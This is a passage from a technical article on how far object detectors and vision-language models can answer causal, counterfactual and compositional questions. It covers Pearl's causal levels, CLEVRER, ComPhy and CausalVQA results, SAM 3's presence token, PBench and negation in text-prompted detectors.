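Even if the bucket touched the pipes, it may not have made them roll. In a second video, the bucket taps the stack lightly just as a worker pulls out the wedge holding it in place, and the pipes would have rolled without the tap. If the detector has no class for wedges and the worker makes the same movements in both videos, the tracks are identical, but the answer to "Did the bucket make the pipes roll?" is yes for the first video and no for the second.

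### A tied ladder and a free one

Two still photographs give a simpler minimal pair. In one, a cord ties the top of a ladder to a bracket on the wall. In the other, the ladder stands in the same place with no cord. If someone dragged the ladder's foot far enough from the wall, the free ladder would slide down, but the cord would hold the tied one up. The detector returns the same ladder box for both photographs, so no program that receives only the boxes can correctly answer "Would the ladder fall if its foot were moved?" for both.

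If the cord is visible, the site operator can add a "cord" class, which makes the two lists different. A program then also needs a rule for what a cord does to a ladder, and another for when a free ladder slides. For a ladder of even weight leaning on a smooth wall at an angle θ to the ground, the second rule is short. The foot holds only if

μ ≥ 1 / (2 tan θ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction between the foot and the ground. A 4-metre ladder with its foot 1 metre from the wall needs a coefficient of at least 0.13. With its foot 2.5 metres out, it needs 0.40. If the ground provides 0.3, the ladder stands in the first position and slides in the second.

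A good depth map could supply the ladder's angle, but boxes, masks and depth values don't include friction. A photograph may not show friction either, and the top of the ladder may hide the cord. The program therefore lacks facts about this ladder as well as a model of how objects act on one another.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels:

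- **Association:** Of the ladders whose foot someone moved, how many fell?
- **Intervention:** If we move a ladder's foot, how likely is it to fall?
- **Counterfactual:** This ladder stayed up. Would it have fallen if someone had moved its foot?

The first two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a site has 100 ladders, half of them tied. If a ladder's foot moves, a tied ladder stays up and an untied one falls. Workers know this, so they have moved the feet of 40 tied ladders and only 2 untied ones. Of those 42 ladders, 2 fell, or about 5 percent. If the manager moved the feet of all 100, 50 percent would fall.

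An experiment answers the intervention question but may leave the counterfactual one open. Suppose managers at two other sites each choose half of their ladders at random and move the feet of those ladders outwards. At the first site, half of all the ladders are broken and fall whether or not they are moved, and the rest stand either way. At the second, half are too steep and fall unless someone moves the foot out, and the other half slide and fall if someone does. In both experiments, half of the moved ladders fall, and so do half of the unmoved ones. But a ladder that stood unmoved at the first site would also have stood if someone had moved it, while one that stood unmoved at the second would have fallen.

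The causal hierarchy theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that for almost all causal models, knowing all the answers at one level of the hierarchy doesn't determine all the answers at the next. A system that has learned only which boxes tend to go with which outcomes therefore can't generally work out what an intervention would do, however many photographs it was trained on.

The theorem does not prove that a vision system can't answer causal questions. Extra assumptions, such as a manager's knowledge of what cords do, can make such questions answerable. A network may also learn from text that describes experiments, from videos of people moving things, or from correct answers to causal questions. The theorem also doesn't explain the tied-ladder pair, where even a perfect model of ladders fails because the list doesn't record which ladder has the cord.

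Pearl's method answers a counterfactual question in three steps. It infers the hidden facts of the case from what happened, changes the one thing the question is about, and works out what follows. Several systems for video go through similar steps.

### CLEVRER's collision videos

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) tests all four kinds of question while keeping recognition easy. It has 20,000 computer-generated videos, each five seconds long, of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding and colliding on a flat surface. The objects come in the same colours and materials as CLEVR's, but they are all the same size, and no two in the same video look identical.

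To make each video, the generator starts with one moving object, adds another on a collision course with it, and repeats. It simulates seven seconds of motion but shows only the first five, and the last two provide the answers to questions about the future.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | What shape is the second object to hit the green one? |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which of these is responsible for the collision between the two spheres? |
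| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | What will happen without the rubber sphere? |

Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other types are multiple choice, with two options for predictive questions and up to four for the rest. Several options can be correct, and a system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly.

For explanatory questions, the generator records a graph of causes. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the graph lists the first collision as a cause of the second. An event counts as responsible for a later one if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. This definition makes the answers easy to compute, but it's looser than the everyday meaning of "responsible". If the sphere only grazed the cube and would have hit the cylinder anyway, the graze still counts as responsible for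 the second collision.

### NS-DR: detect, simulate, then run a program

Yi and colleagues also built a system for these questions, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR). It has four parts:

1. Mask R-CNN finds the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. A learned dynamics model predicts how the objects will move and which will collide.
3. A language network translates the question into a functional program.
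4. An executor, written by hand in Python, runs the program on the observed and predicted events.

The dynamics model, PropNet, treats the scene as a graph with objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It predicts each object's next state by passing information along the edges, so that one object's motion can affect another's. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step.

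For "What will happen without the rubber sphere?", NS-DR deletes the sphere's node and every edge attached to it, then runs the dynamics model to get a new set of events. One option might be that the cube hits the metal sphere. In simplified form, the program is

`belongs_to(cube_hits_metal_sphere, get_counterfactual(remove = rubber_sphere))`

and it returns yes if that collision appears among the new events. Detection provides the objects, but the collision itself exists only in the simulation.

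Yi and colleagues compared NS-DR with networks that have no explicit model of dynamics. The best on descriptive questions was MAC, a general question-answering network that they adapted to video. They tested it with and without added object masks and attributes:

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| MAC with object masks and attributes | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
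| MAC | 85.6% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Random answers | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |

MAC is almost as good as NS-DR at describing what happened but far worse at answering questions about causes, predictions and counterfactuals. Adding object information raised MAC's scores on all three, most of all on predictions, but they remained well below NS-DR's. TVQA+, another network with object features, reached 48.9 percent on predictive questions and only 4.1 percent on counterfactual ones.

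The comparison is not quite even, because NS-DR learned from labelled masks and attributes and from 1,000 example programs, and its executor already contains the logic of CLEVRER's questions. Its counterfactual score is low for a system with so much help. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics model, whose errors accumulate from step to step in long simulations.

A variant of NS-DR tested whether collisions can be found from objects' paths alone. Its dynamics model predicted only motion, and a program inferred a collision whenever objects suddenly changed velocity. Accuracy fell from 68.7 to 54.1 percent on predictive questions, but only from 88.1 to 85.8 percent on descriptive questions and hardly at all on counterfactual ones.

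### Causal answers without explicit symbols

Yi and colleagues concluded that causal questions require object representations combined with a model of dynamics, and they used symbols to join the two. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) soon challenged the need for separate modules. Its network, Aloe, has no program executor and runs no simulation.

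Aloe first divides each frame into eight slots, most of which capture one object each, and turns every slot into a vector of numbers. It learns this division without labels. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, then takes the vectors from 25 frames and the words of the question and returns an answer. Aloe trains with the correct answers as its only labels, and it also has to fill in object vectors that the researchers have hidden.

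| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL, a later system that also runs programs | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

So explicit symbols weren't necessary on this test, but representing the scene as objects mattered a great deal. When Ding and colleagues replaced the object vectors with features from a plain grid, counterfactual accuracy fell from 75.6 to 32.4 percent. Removing only the training task of filling in hidden objects lowered it to 68.7 percent. That task rewards learning how objects move, so Aloe probably has some internal model of dynamics, though not one that anybody can read as a list of predicted collisions.

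Ding and colleagues also found a weakness in CLEVRER. About 47 percent of the counterfactual questions ask about removing an object that never collided with anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the rest, a program can answer about 45 percent correctly by reporting what happened in the actual video. So only about 29 percent of the counterfactual questions (0.53 × 0.55) require working out how events would have differed. On those, Aloe scored 59.8 percent, well above chance but well below 75.6.

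Aloe did better on ACRE, a test of whether a system can distinguish causes from things that merely occur together. Six pictures show objects on a machine that lights up if at least one object is a "Blicket". The system must then say whether a new combination will light the machine, will not light it, or can't be judged from the pictures. If object A has appeared only alongside a known Blicket, the light was on every time, but A may not be a Blicket itself. On such cases, Aloe scored 94.5 percent in one version of the test, compared with 16.1 percent for an earlier system with symbolic components. A network can evidently learn to go beyond simple association when its training includes questions that require it.

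*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used CLEVRER to test a model trained to predict how object vectors change over time. In training, the researchers hid some objects in all but the earliest frame, so the model had to infer those objects' motion from the others. The model then extended each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a version of Aloe answered questions about the extended video. Hiding four of the seven object vectors raised counterfactual accuracy from 47.7 to 68.8 percent. With a different object encoder, hiding two worked best, and hiding four made the model worse than hiding none. Nam and colleagues use "causal" in the name to mean stable patterns of prediction over time, and don't claim that the model identifies true causes.

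### Hidden mass and charge

All CLEVRER objects behave alike in a collision, so the appearance and motion of an object are enough to predict what it will do. Real objects have properties that don't show. If a moving ball hits a stationary one head-on and no energy is lost, its speed afterwards is

*v*′ = *v* (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₁ is the mass of the moving ball and *m*₂ the mass of the other. With equal masses, the moving ball stops. If it is five times heavier, it carries on at two thirds of its speed. Two videos that end just before the impact can have identical boxes in every frame and still have different continuations.

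The same formula can be used to infer the balls' relative masses. If an earlier video of the two balls shows the first one keeping two thirds of its speed, it must be five times as heavy as the second. *ComPhy* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this kind of inference. Every set of questions comes with one five-second target video and four two-second reference videos, in which some of the same objects attract, repel or hit one another. Each object is either heavy or light, and positively charged, negatively charged or uncharged. An object's appearance doesn't indicate its mass or charge, so a red sphere may be heavy in one set and light in the next. The counterfactual questions ask what would happen if an object had a different mass or charge.

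Chen and colleagues' own system, the Compositional Physics Learner (CPL), follows Pearl's three steps quite closely. Mask R-CNN detects the objects and their paths. A second network infers the hidden properties from the paths in all five videos. CPL then changes the property named in the question, predicts new motion from the first three frames of the target video, and runs a program on the result.

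| System | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.7% | 22.6% | 9.1% |
| MAC | 68.6% | 32.2% | 16.0% |
| Aloe with reference videos | 57.7% | 37.1% | 22.2% |
| CPL | 80.5% | 56.4% | 29.1% |
| CPL given all true properties | 100% | 74.0% | 35.3% |
| People | 90.6% | 75.9% | 52.9% |

With the reference videos, CPL identified mass correctly 90.4 percent of the time, while a similar network that had only the target video did so 59.4 percent of the time. Aloe gained little from the reference videos. Chen and colleagues suspect that Aloe had learned general patterns from thousands of training examples and couldn't adapt to new objects from four short videos.

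The row with true properties is the most relevant to object lists. That version of CPL received the true appearance, mass and charge of every object, along with every event in the video, and it answered all the factual questions correctly. It still got nearly two thirds of the counterfactual questions wrong, because its dynamics model was poor at predicting motion that never occurred. People found these questions hard too, although the human figures come from only 14 participants who answered 25 questions each.

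An extension, *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024), adds real videos and introduces a model that learns the hidden properties from videos and language without dense object labels.

### Real and realistic footage

Collisions between coloured blocks are a narrow test of causal understanding. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses first-person videos of people cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles or playing sport. Annotators wrote multiple-choice questions about the videos, each with five options. Every question has two versions, with the wrong answers reworded and the options reordered, and a model has to get both right.

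| Type of question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 64.6% | 76.0% | 90.6% |
| Planning | 53.9% | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| Hypothetical | 34.3% | 52.2% | 75.9% |
| Counterfactual | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.6% |
| Anticipation | 37.0% | 45.2% | 83.5% |
| All 793 questions | 51.0% | 61.7% | 84.8% |

Gemini scored within 15 points of people when describing events, but 38 points below them when anticipating what would happen next. Some of the gap comes from how Foss and colleagues built and ran the test. They removed questions that a text-only language model could answer. They also favoured people by removing questions on which most people disagreed with the official answer. The two models in the table saw only ten frames per clip, and Gemini ran with its "thinking" mode off.

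The labels also don't always match Pearl's levels. One question labelled counterfactual asks whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away. The correct answer is that there is one on the blue floor, and an object detector that found the balls would provide most of the information needed to answer the question.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests a more basic ability, which is telling possible events from impossible ones. The videos are simulations with realistic lighting and textures, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so a model can't succeed by judging the ball's motion alone. The tests also use moments when something hides the object or the camera looks away, when a detector would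 return no box for it.

People judged 96.4 percent of the main videos correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6 percent, where guessing gives 50, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result over several runs. They also tested V-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Its answer counted as correct if its predictions were further off for the impossible video than for the possible one. V-JEPA scored 53.8 percent, compared with 98.3 percent on the first, visually simpler IntPhys benchmark. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 percent on the newer benchmark.

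These results are for models from 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The best score on the counting benchmark CountQA, for example, roughly doubled in about a year. Meta FAIR accepts newer entries for both tests on its *Leaderboard* and keeps the answers private so that developers can't train on them. The leaderboard also covers a third test, from *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025), which pairs videos that differ only slightly but have opposite answers to the same question.

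Two papers from 2026 report that models still have difficulty with causal questions. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* pairs more than 3,000 questions about images and videos with expert-drawn graphs of the relevant causes, and finds that models often give plausible but wrong answers. *CaST-Bench* asks models to name the cause of an outcome and locate the chain of events that led to it. It reports that current models struggle on its 2,066 questions but do better when their reasoning includes an accurately located chain.

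Video generators could in principle supply the missing simulation by showing what would happen if someone moved the ladder. The outcome has to depend correctly on the change, so a convincing video isn't enough. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a generator's output changes when its input does.

### Which event caused which

A test on still images produced some of the lowest scores. *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (Weng, Li and colleagues, EACL 2026) gave models a photograph and two captions that differ only in the direction of cause. For a photograph of a woman with an umbrella, one caption says she has the umbrella because of the rain, and the other says it is raining because of the umbrella. The test covers 5,458 images and 12 ways of expressing cause, such as "is due to" and "leads to".

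Thirteen vision-language models scored between 42 and 58 percent on a test where guessing gives 50 percent. People scored 98 to 99 percent. Nine of the models were also tested on recognising the objects and activities in the same photographs, and scored between 72 and 96 percent. Weng and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what is in a scene but not how its events are related.

The detailed results suggest that wording is a large part of the problem. NegCLIP was right 60 to 70 percent of the time with phrases that put the effect first, such as "is caused by", but only 26 to 39 percent of the time with phrases that put the cause first. A model that favored captions mentioning the effect before the cause, such as the umbrella before the rain, would show the same pattern. People also hardly need the image to know that umbrellas don't cause rain, so the test may measure understanding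 of causal language more than vision. The models tested were mostly old or small, and none were leading commercial systems.

One explanation is that training captions rarely state causes. In a sample of 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a collection widely used for training, only 0.08 percent contained an explicit causal expression. When Weng and colleagues trained NegCLIP further on 4,891 examples with captions in both directions, its accuracy rose from 50.9 to 61.5 percent on similar images and from 51.3 to 57.4 percent on images from a different source.

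### What people are trying to do

Some "why" questions are about purpose. A worker with both hands on a ladder may be steadying it for a colleague or about to carry it away, and a detector can produce the same bounding boxes in both cases.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a 2019 dataset by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, contains questions about scenes from films. Each question comes with the detected people and objects already marked and refers to them directly, as in "Why is person 4 pointing at person 1?" A model chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons for it. Even with the people and objects marked, the best model in the original study chose the right answer only about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for people. For the answer and the reason together, the model scored 44 percent and people scored 85 percent.

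The gap has since become much smaller. GPT4RoI, a vision-language model from 2023, reached 81.6 percent on answers and reasons together. Better recognition may account for part of the rise. Weng and colleagues examined 100 of VCR's causal questions and found that a model could answer 46 of them just by identifying objects and activities. One of these questions is why a person is holding on to a rope, and the correct answer is to avoid being washed away. A model can rule out the other three answers because the picture contains no train tracks and the person is neither tying the rope to anything nor climbing over the boat.

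## Detectors and segmenters that accept text prompts

An open-vocabulary model, unlike YOLO or Mask R-CNN, takes a phrase along with the photograph and returns the objects that match the phrase. A site operator can type "helmet" or "ladder" without retraining the model.

*SL-Ground* (2026) defines the task as a function of an image and a set of text descriptions. For each object it finds, the model returns a box, one of the descriptions and a score. Compared with an ordinary detector, *f* has gained an input:

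*f*(image, phrase) = object list

Text prompts weaken the argument from minimal pairs. Given the phrase "person wearing a helmet", a model could in principle return A's box when A is wearing helmet 1 and no box when the helmet is hanging behind A's head, because the two photographs differ. The user would also supply the label, so nobody would have to train a detector on hundreds of millions of descriptions. Only experiments can show how well current models interpret such phrases.

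### How a phrase steers a detector

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering Negation*, describe a design shared by several text-prompted detectors, including Grounding DINO. An image encoder computes a vector of numbers for each candidate region, and a language encoder computes vectors for the phrase. A fusion module then updates each set of vectors using the other. The match score is the product of the two results:

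score = *p* · *r* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …

where *p* comes from the text and *r* from the region. Training raises the score of a region and the words that describe it, lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, and adjusts the boxes.

An ordinary detector learns a fixed set of weights for each class. Here the vector *p* replaces those weights, and the model computes it for each phrase. If the language encoder gives "hard hat" a vector close to that of "helmet", the detector can find hard hats even if no box in its training data has that label.

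Models differ in how early they combine the image and the text. Grounding DINO mixes them throughout the network. Google's OWLv2 encodes them separately and compares the final vectors. It can therefore reuse its text vectors for many images, but the text does not influence which features it extracts from an image.

### SAM 3 step by step

Suppose a user gives SAM 3 the building-site photograph and the phrase "yellow helmet". Carion and colleagues describe the following steps:

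1. **Encoding.** The image encoder turns each patch of a 72-by-72 grid into a vector. The text encoder does the same for the phrase, which can have up to 32 tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Both encoders learned from 5.4 billion images paired with text.
2. **Fusion.** In six layers, the vector for every patch takes in information from the phrase. After this step, the image features themselves depend on what the user typed.
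3. **Object queries.** The model has 200 learned vectors called object queries, each of which can return one object. (They have nothing to do with the user's query.) Over six more layers, they exchange information with one another, the phrase and the image. Each produces a match score and a box, and a separate part of the network draws the mask.
4. **Presence.** One extra vector, the presence token, estimates whether anything in the image fits the phrase at all.

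The final score multiplies two probabilities:

P(object matches phrase) = P(object matches phrase | phrase appears in image) × P(phrase appears in image)

If helmet 1 is yellow, its query might score 0.9 and the presence token 0.95, which multiply to a final score of 0.86. If the photograph contains only white helmets, a query might still score 0.8 because a white helmet is the best candidate. A presence score of 0.1 would lower the final score to 0.08, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the detection.

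Carion and colleagues separated the two estimates because they need different information. Deciding whether an object is present often requires context from the whole image, while drawing its outline depends on a small area. All the queries share one presence score, so a low score can remove every candidate, but the score can't distinguish one candidate from another. If helmet 1 is yellow and helmet 2 is white, the presence score is high, and only the individual match scores can exclude helmet 2.

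SAM 3's main benchmark, SA-Co, separately scores how well a model masks the objects a phrase describes and how well it judges whether they are present. The mask score runs from 0 to 100 and covers only cases where the phrase applies. The presence score is a correlation between the model's judgments and the truth, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The overall score is the product of the two, so a mask score of 66 and a presence score of 0.82 give about 54.

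Adding the presence token raised the presence correlation from 0.77 to 0.82. The mask score fell by two points, but the overall score rose from 50.7 to 52.2. The training examples had a larger effect. Carion and colleagues collected "hard negatives", phrases for absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had drawn masks for. Increasing these from zero to 30 per image raised the presence correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and hardly changed the mask score.

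Among older models too, one can be better than another at finding objects but worse at rejecting phrases that match nothing in the image. The small version of Grounding DINO beats OWLv2 on COCO, with an average precision of 45.7 to OWLv2's 38.2. But on the part of SA-Co where three people annotated every image, Grounding DINO scores 3.3 and OWLv2 scores 17.3. SAM 3 scores 54.1 on the same images, and people score 72.8. *Falcon Perception* (2026), a report on a competing model, lists presence correlations of 0.15 for Grounding DINO, 0.46 for OWLv2 and 0.82 for SAM 3. A detector that returns a box for almost any phrase is unreliable for answering questions such as "Is there a yellow helmet?"

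### What SAM 3's designers rule out

SAM 3 is meant for simple noun phrases, which Carion and colleagues define as a noun with optional modifiers. They write that it doesn't support more than one or two attributes, or longer phrases such as referring expressions. The model card also lists complex text queries and referring expressions as out of scope. "Person on the ladder" is a referring expression, so the first step of the helmet question is already outside the model's intended use. The whole question would fit within 32 tokens, so its length is not the obstacle.

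Some simple phrases also cause trouble. SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms, such as types of aircraft, without further training. Its behaviour is undefined for matters of opinion, such as "magnificent painting". Other phrases are ambiguous. Annotators had to decide whether "person" includes the backpack someone is wearing, and whether it applies to a person in a painting. A model trained on both readings tends to return both at once, so SAM 3 has two output branches and a classifier that chooses between them. This reduced overlapping objects by 15 percent.

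SAM 3.1 is mainly faster than SAM 3. It processes objects jointly in groups of up to 16, which makes tracking 128 objects about five times faster. Its scores for finding objects that match a phrase are within about two points of SAM 3's on all three parts of the SA-Co video test.

*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) takes a different view, describing the change from clicks to text as turning segmentation into "a semantic reasoning task". In its example, SAM 3 finds every apple in an orchard photograph that matches "ripe apples", whereas SAM 2 would have needed the user to mark each one. This is an advance in recognition, and telling ripe apples from unripe ones does use the meaning of a word, but each apple can be judged by its own appearance. "The ripest apple on the lowest branch" would require comparing apples and relating them to branches, and SAM 3's designers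 do not claim it can do either.

### From masks to answers

Even a model that interprets every phrase correctly returns masks, and most questions need something else:

| Question | Prompts | Work left for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects are ladders? | "ladder" | None |
| Is there a yellow helmet? | "yellow helmet" | Check whether any mask remains |
| How many people are there? | "person" | Count the masks |
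| Are there more people than helmets? | "person", "helmet" | Count both sets and compare |
| How many people are wearing helmets? | "person", "helmet" | Match helmets to heads |
| Would the ladder fall if its foot moved? | "ladder", "cord" | Work out the effect of the cord and the friction |

A mask directly answers only "which" questions. Questions about existence or number need one more line of code to check for masks or count them, and SAM 3's counts are about as accurate as those of leading vision-language models from 2025.

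For the fifth question, the user could try prompting SAM 3 with "helmeted person", a noun with a modifier, and count the masks. If SAM 3 interprets the prompt correctly, it does the filtering from the photograph, and the program no longer needs a rule about the top fifth of a person's box. Text prompts can therefore move some of the work from the program into the detector, but not all of it, because no set of pixels can represent "more" or "because".

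### PBench: one skill at a time

*Falcon Perception* introduces PBench, a benchmark that measures how much of this filtering current models can do. It has about 5,000 samples, and each prompt depends mainly on one skill. For example, prompts about printed text don't include words such as "left", and prompts about position don't mention text. About 400 more samples show crowded scenes.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

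F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three objects fit the phrase and a model returns two of them plus two wrong ones, precision is 1/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The table gives F1 out of 100 for SAM 3, Falcon Perception (from the research institute TII) and Qwen3-VL-30B, a much larger vision-language model. Qwen returns only boxes, so the testers used SAM to turn them into masks.

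| Skill | Example prompt | SAM 3 | Falcon Perception | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects | "car" | 64.3 | 65.1 | 69.2 |
| Attributes | "red car" | 54.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Text in the image | "Diet Coke bottle" | 24.6 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| Spatial position | "third window from left" | 31.6 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Relations | "person holding umbrella" | 33.3 | 49.1 | 55.2 |
| Crowded scenes | a simple noun | 58.4 | 72.6 | 8.9 |

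SAM 3 scores about half as high on relations as on simple objects. Its score of 33.3 on relations may overstate how well it handles them, because a model that used only the noun would still get partial credit. If the prompt is "person holding an umbrella" and only one of the five people in view is holding one, returning all five gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33.

Falcon Perception leads SAM 3 by 22 points on position and 16 on relations, although it has fewer parameters (about 0.6 billion, compared with 0.85 billion). The two models are almost equal on simple objects, so general skill at finding objects doesn't explain the lead. Falcon also returns masks, so part of SAM 3's weakness comes from its training and architecture rather than from the task of producing masks.

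SAM 3 and Falcon differ in both architecture and training data, so PBench can't show which matters more. SAM 3 processes image and text in separate encoders before combining them. Falcon uses one network in which the text has access to the image at every layer. It first outputs whether the phrase applies, then the centre, size and mask of each object in turn. About 40 percent of Falcon's automatically listed training examples involved printed text, position or relations, which mostly fall outside the kind of phrase SAM 3 was built for.

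Falcon has an advantage in this comparison because members of the team that trained it also built the benchmark and organised the training data by the same levels of difficulty. The labels for the harder levels came largely from vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-30B. The team accepted a label when two models agreed on the boxes and sent many of the disagreements to human annotators. Falcon therefore learned to interpret relations partly from models that could already do so. An independent benchmark might show a smaller lead, though SAM 3's drop on phrases outside its stated scope is to be expected from its designers' description.

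The vision-language model does by far the worst in crowded scenes. SAM 3's limit of 200 object queries may also lower its score there, because some of these images contain up to about 600 matching objects. With 600 objects, even 200 perfect masks would give a recall of one third and an F1 of 50. Falcon has no such fixed limit, but it needs high-resolution images. It scored 3.9 on these scenes with images 448 pixels on a side and 61.0 with images 1,024 pixels on a side.

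Falcon is worse than SAM 3 at recognising when nothing in an image matches a phrase, with a presence correlation on SA-Co of 0.64 compared with 0.82. Falcon's developers attribute this to the architecture. Most of SAM 3's 200 queries match nothing in a typical image, so ordinary training teaches them to return nothing. Falcon learns this only from explicit negative examples, and without them its overall score falls to zero. SAM 3's presence token would therefore probably work better for a question such as how many people are holding umbrellas when nobody is, provided that SAM 3 can interpret the phrase.

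### Training SAM 3 to follow instructions

Starting from SAM 3 itself is a more direct way to test whether training can overcome its limits. *SAM3-I* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original network fixed and adds small trainable modules to its text encoder and detector. One set of modules is trained on instructions that name the object and add conditions, such as "the black pipe with the chrome exhaust tip". A second set, built on the first, is trained on instructions that describe a function or action without naming the object. The additions increase the model's size from about 0.8 to 1.1 billion parameters.

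The training data, HMPL-Instruct, has about 850,000 instructions for objects and parts of objects in 44,109 images. Li and colleagues compared SAM3-I with SAM 3 Agent, in which a vision-language model turns the instruction into short phrases for SAM 3 and checks the masks. The score is the average IoU between the predicted and correct masks:

| Test | SAM 3 Agent | SAM3-I |
|---|---|---|
| HMPL-Instruct, object named | 28.4 | 59.7 |
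| HMPL-Instruct, object not named | 26.4 | 49.0 |
| RefCOCO | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| Ref-ZOM | 65.0 | 73.6 |

SAM3-I's large lead on HMPL-Instruct is partly due to training on that dataset's training images, which the agent did not do. The original SAM 3 scored only 29.5 there, even with the short noun phrases it was designed for. More than half of the dataset's masks are parts of objects, and SAM3-I probably learned how those parts are outlined in this dataset as well as how to follow instructions. The differences of 5 and 9 points on the two older benchmarks are likely a better guide to how SAM3-I and the agent compare.

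In SAM3-I's experiments, a model trained only on instructions that name the object scored 57.6 on such instructions but 32.9 on instructions that don't name it. Training the second set of modules on instructions that don't name the object raised the lower score to 45.9. The network evidently had the visual information for many of these cases but hadn't been trained to connect it to the wording.

Selecting only some of several similar objects, such as the people wearing helmets in a group where others aren't, remains harder than selecting a single object. When the instruction named the object, SAM3-I scored 48.9 on these subsets, compared with 60.8 on single objects. People had to write the subset instructions because the vision-language models that wrote the others often failed to group subsets consistently. SAM3-I also accepts instructions phrased as questions, but it answers every one with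 a mask.

### Adjectives, long phrases and word order

A text-prompted detector can appear to understand a phrase when it has matched only the noun. If the only car in a photograph is red, the prompts "car" and "red car" have the same correct answer. Prompting with "blue car" tests whether the detector uses the adjective, because it should then return nothing.

*Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) found that replacing an object's adjective with a wrong one barely reduced how well models trained on captions located the object. After training that included captions with wrong adjectives as negative examples, the swap lowered the score, as it should. *Weak-to-Strong Compositional Learning from Generative Models for Language-based Object Detection* (2024) found a similar problem in detectors, which located objects well from true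 descriptions but struggled to reject false ones.

SAM 3 shows a milder form of the problem. On SA-Co's attribute phrases, its masks score 71.0, above its average of 65.9, but its presence correlation is 0.76, below its average of 0.82. When Carion and colleagues replaced its presence score with one from a vision-language model they had trained to check annotations, the correlation rose to 0.91, close to the human 0.95, and the overall score on attribute phrases rose from 54.2 to 71.1. Much of SAM 3's error on these phrases therefore came from misjudging whether the phrase applied at all.

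Long descriptions are difficult too. On D³, a benchmark of 422 descriptions, Grounding DINO's average precision falls from 22.6 for descriptions of one to three words to 16.5 for those of ten or more. For OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, it falls from 20.7 to 5.3.

There is much less direct evidence on word order. A good test would use "the person behind the dog" and "the dog behind the person" on the same photographs, since a detector that relied mainly on nouns would return similar boxes for both. Such errors are plausible because many detectors score each region against individual words, so "dog" can match the dog even when the phrase refers to the person. *SL-Ground* instead represents each description as a single unit. Winoground tested this kind of reversal in vision-language models, not detectors, and PBench's relation prompts don't isolate it, so how well text-prompted detectors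 handle word order is still largely unknown.

### Negation

A safety manager is likely to search for "person without a helmet". On the building site, the correct results are B, who has no helmet, and C, who is carrying one. A detector that responds only to "person" and "helmet" may return A, the only person wearing one.

*What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that several detectors gave the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". Ordinary average precision partly hides this error, because a detector that returns the same box for both phrases still gets credit for the correct one. A stricter version of the measure removes overlapping boxes that a detector returns for contradictory phrases. On the negation part of the OVDEval benchmark, Grounding DINO scored 54.0 on the ordinary measure and 36.8 on the strict one. It also failed to reject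 63.2 percent of the descriptions that fitted nothing.

Training data is one cause. Negation words make up about 0.04 percent of the words in Flickr30k, a widely used caption dataset. Another is that the model splits the phrase into separate tokens and gives "not" little weight. Kang and colleagues addressed both. They generated 91,110 captions about what is and isn't true of particular objects, and they merged each negation word with the word it modifies, counting the negation twice:

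vector for "not lying" = (2 × "not" + "lying") / 3

They then trained less than 0.1 percent of Grounding DINO's parameters. The strict score rose to 47.6. False detections fell, but the detector still returned a box for 44.1 percent of the descriptions that should have matched nothing. In a smaller version of the experiment, the new captions alone cut false detections to 48.6 percent. Merging the words as well barely changed that figure but raised the strict score by nearly 3 points.

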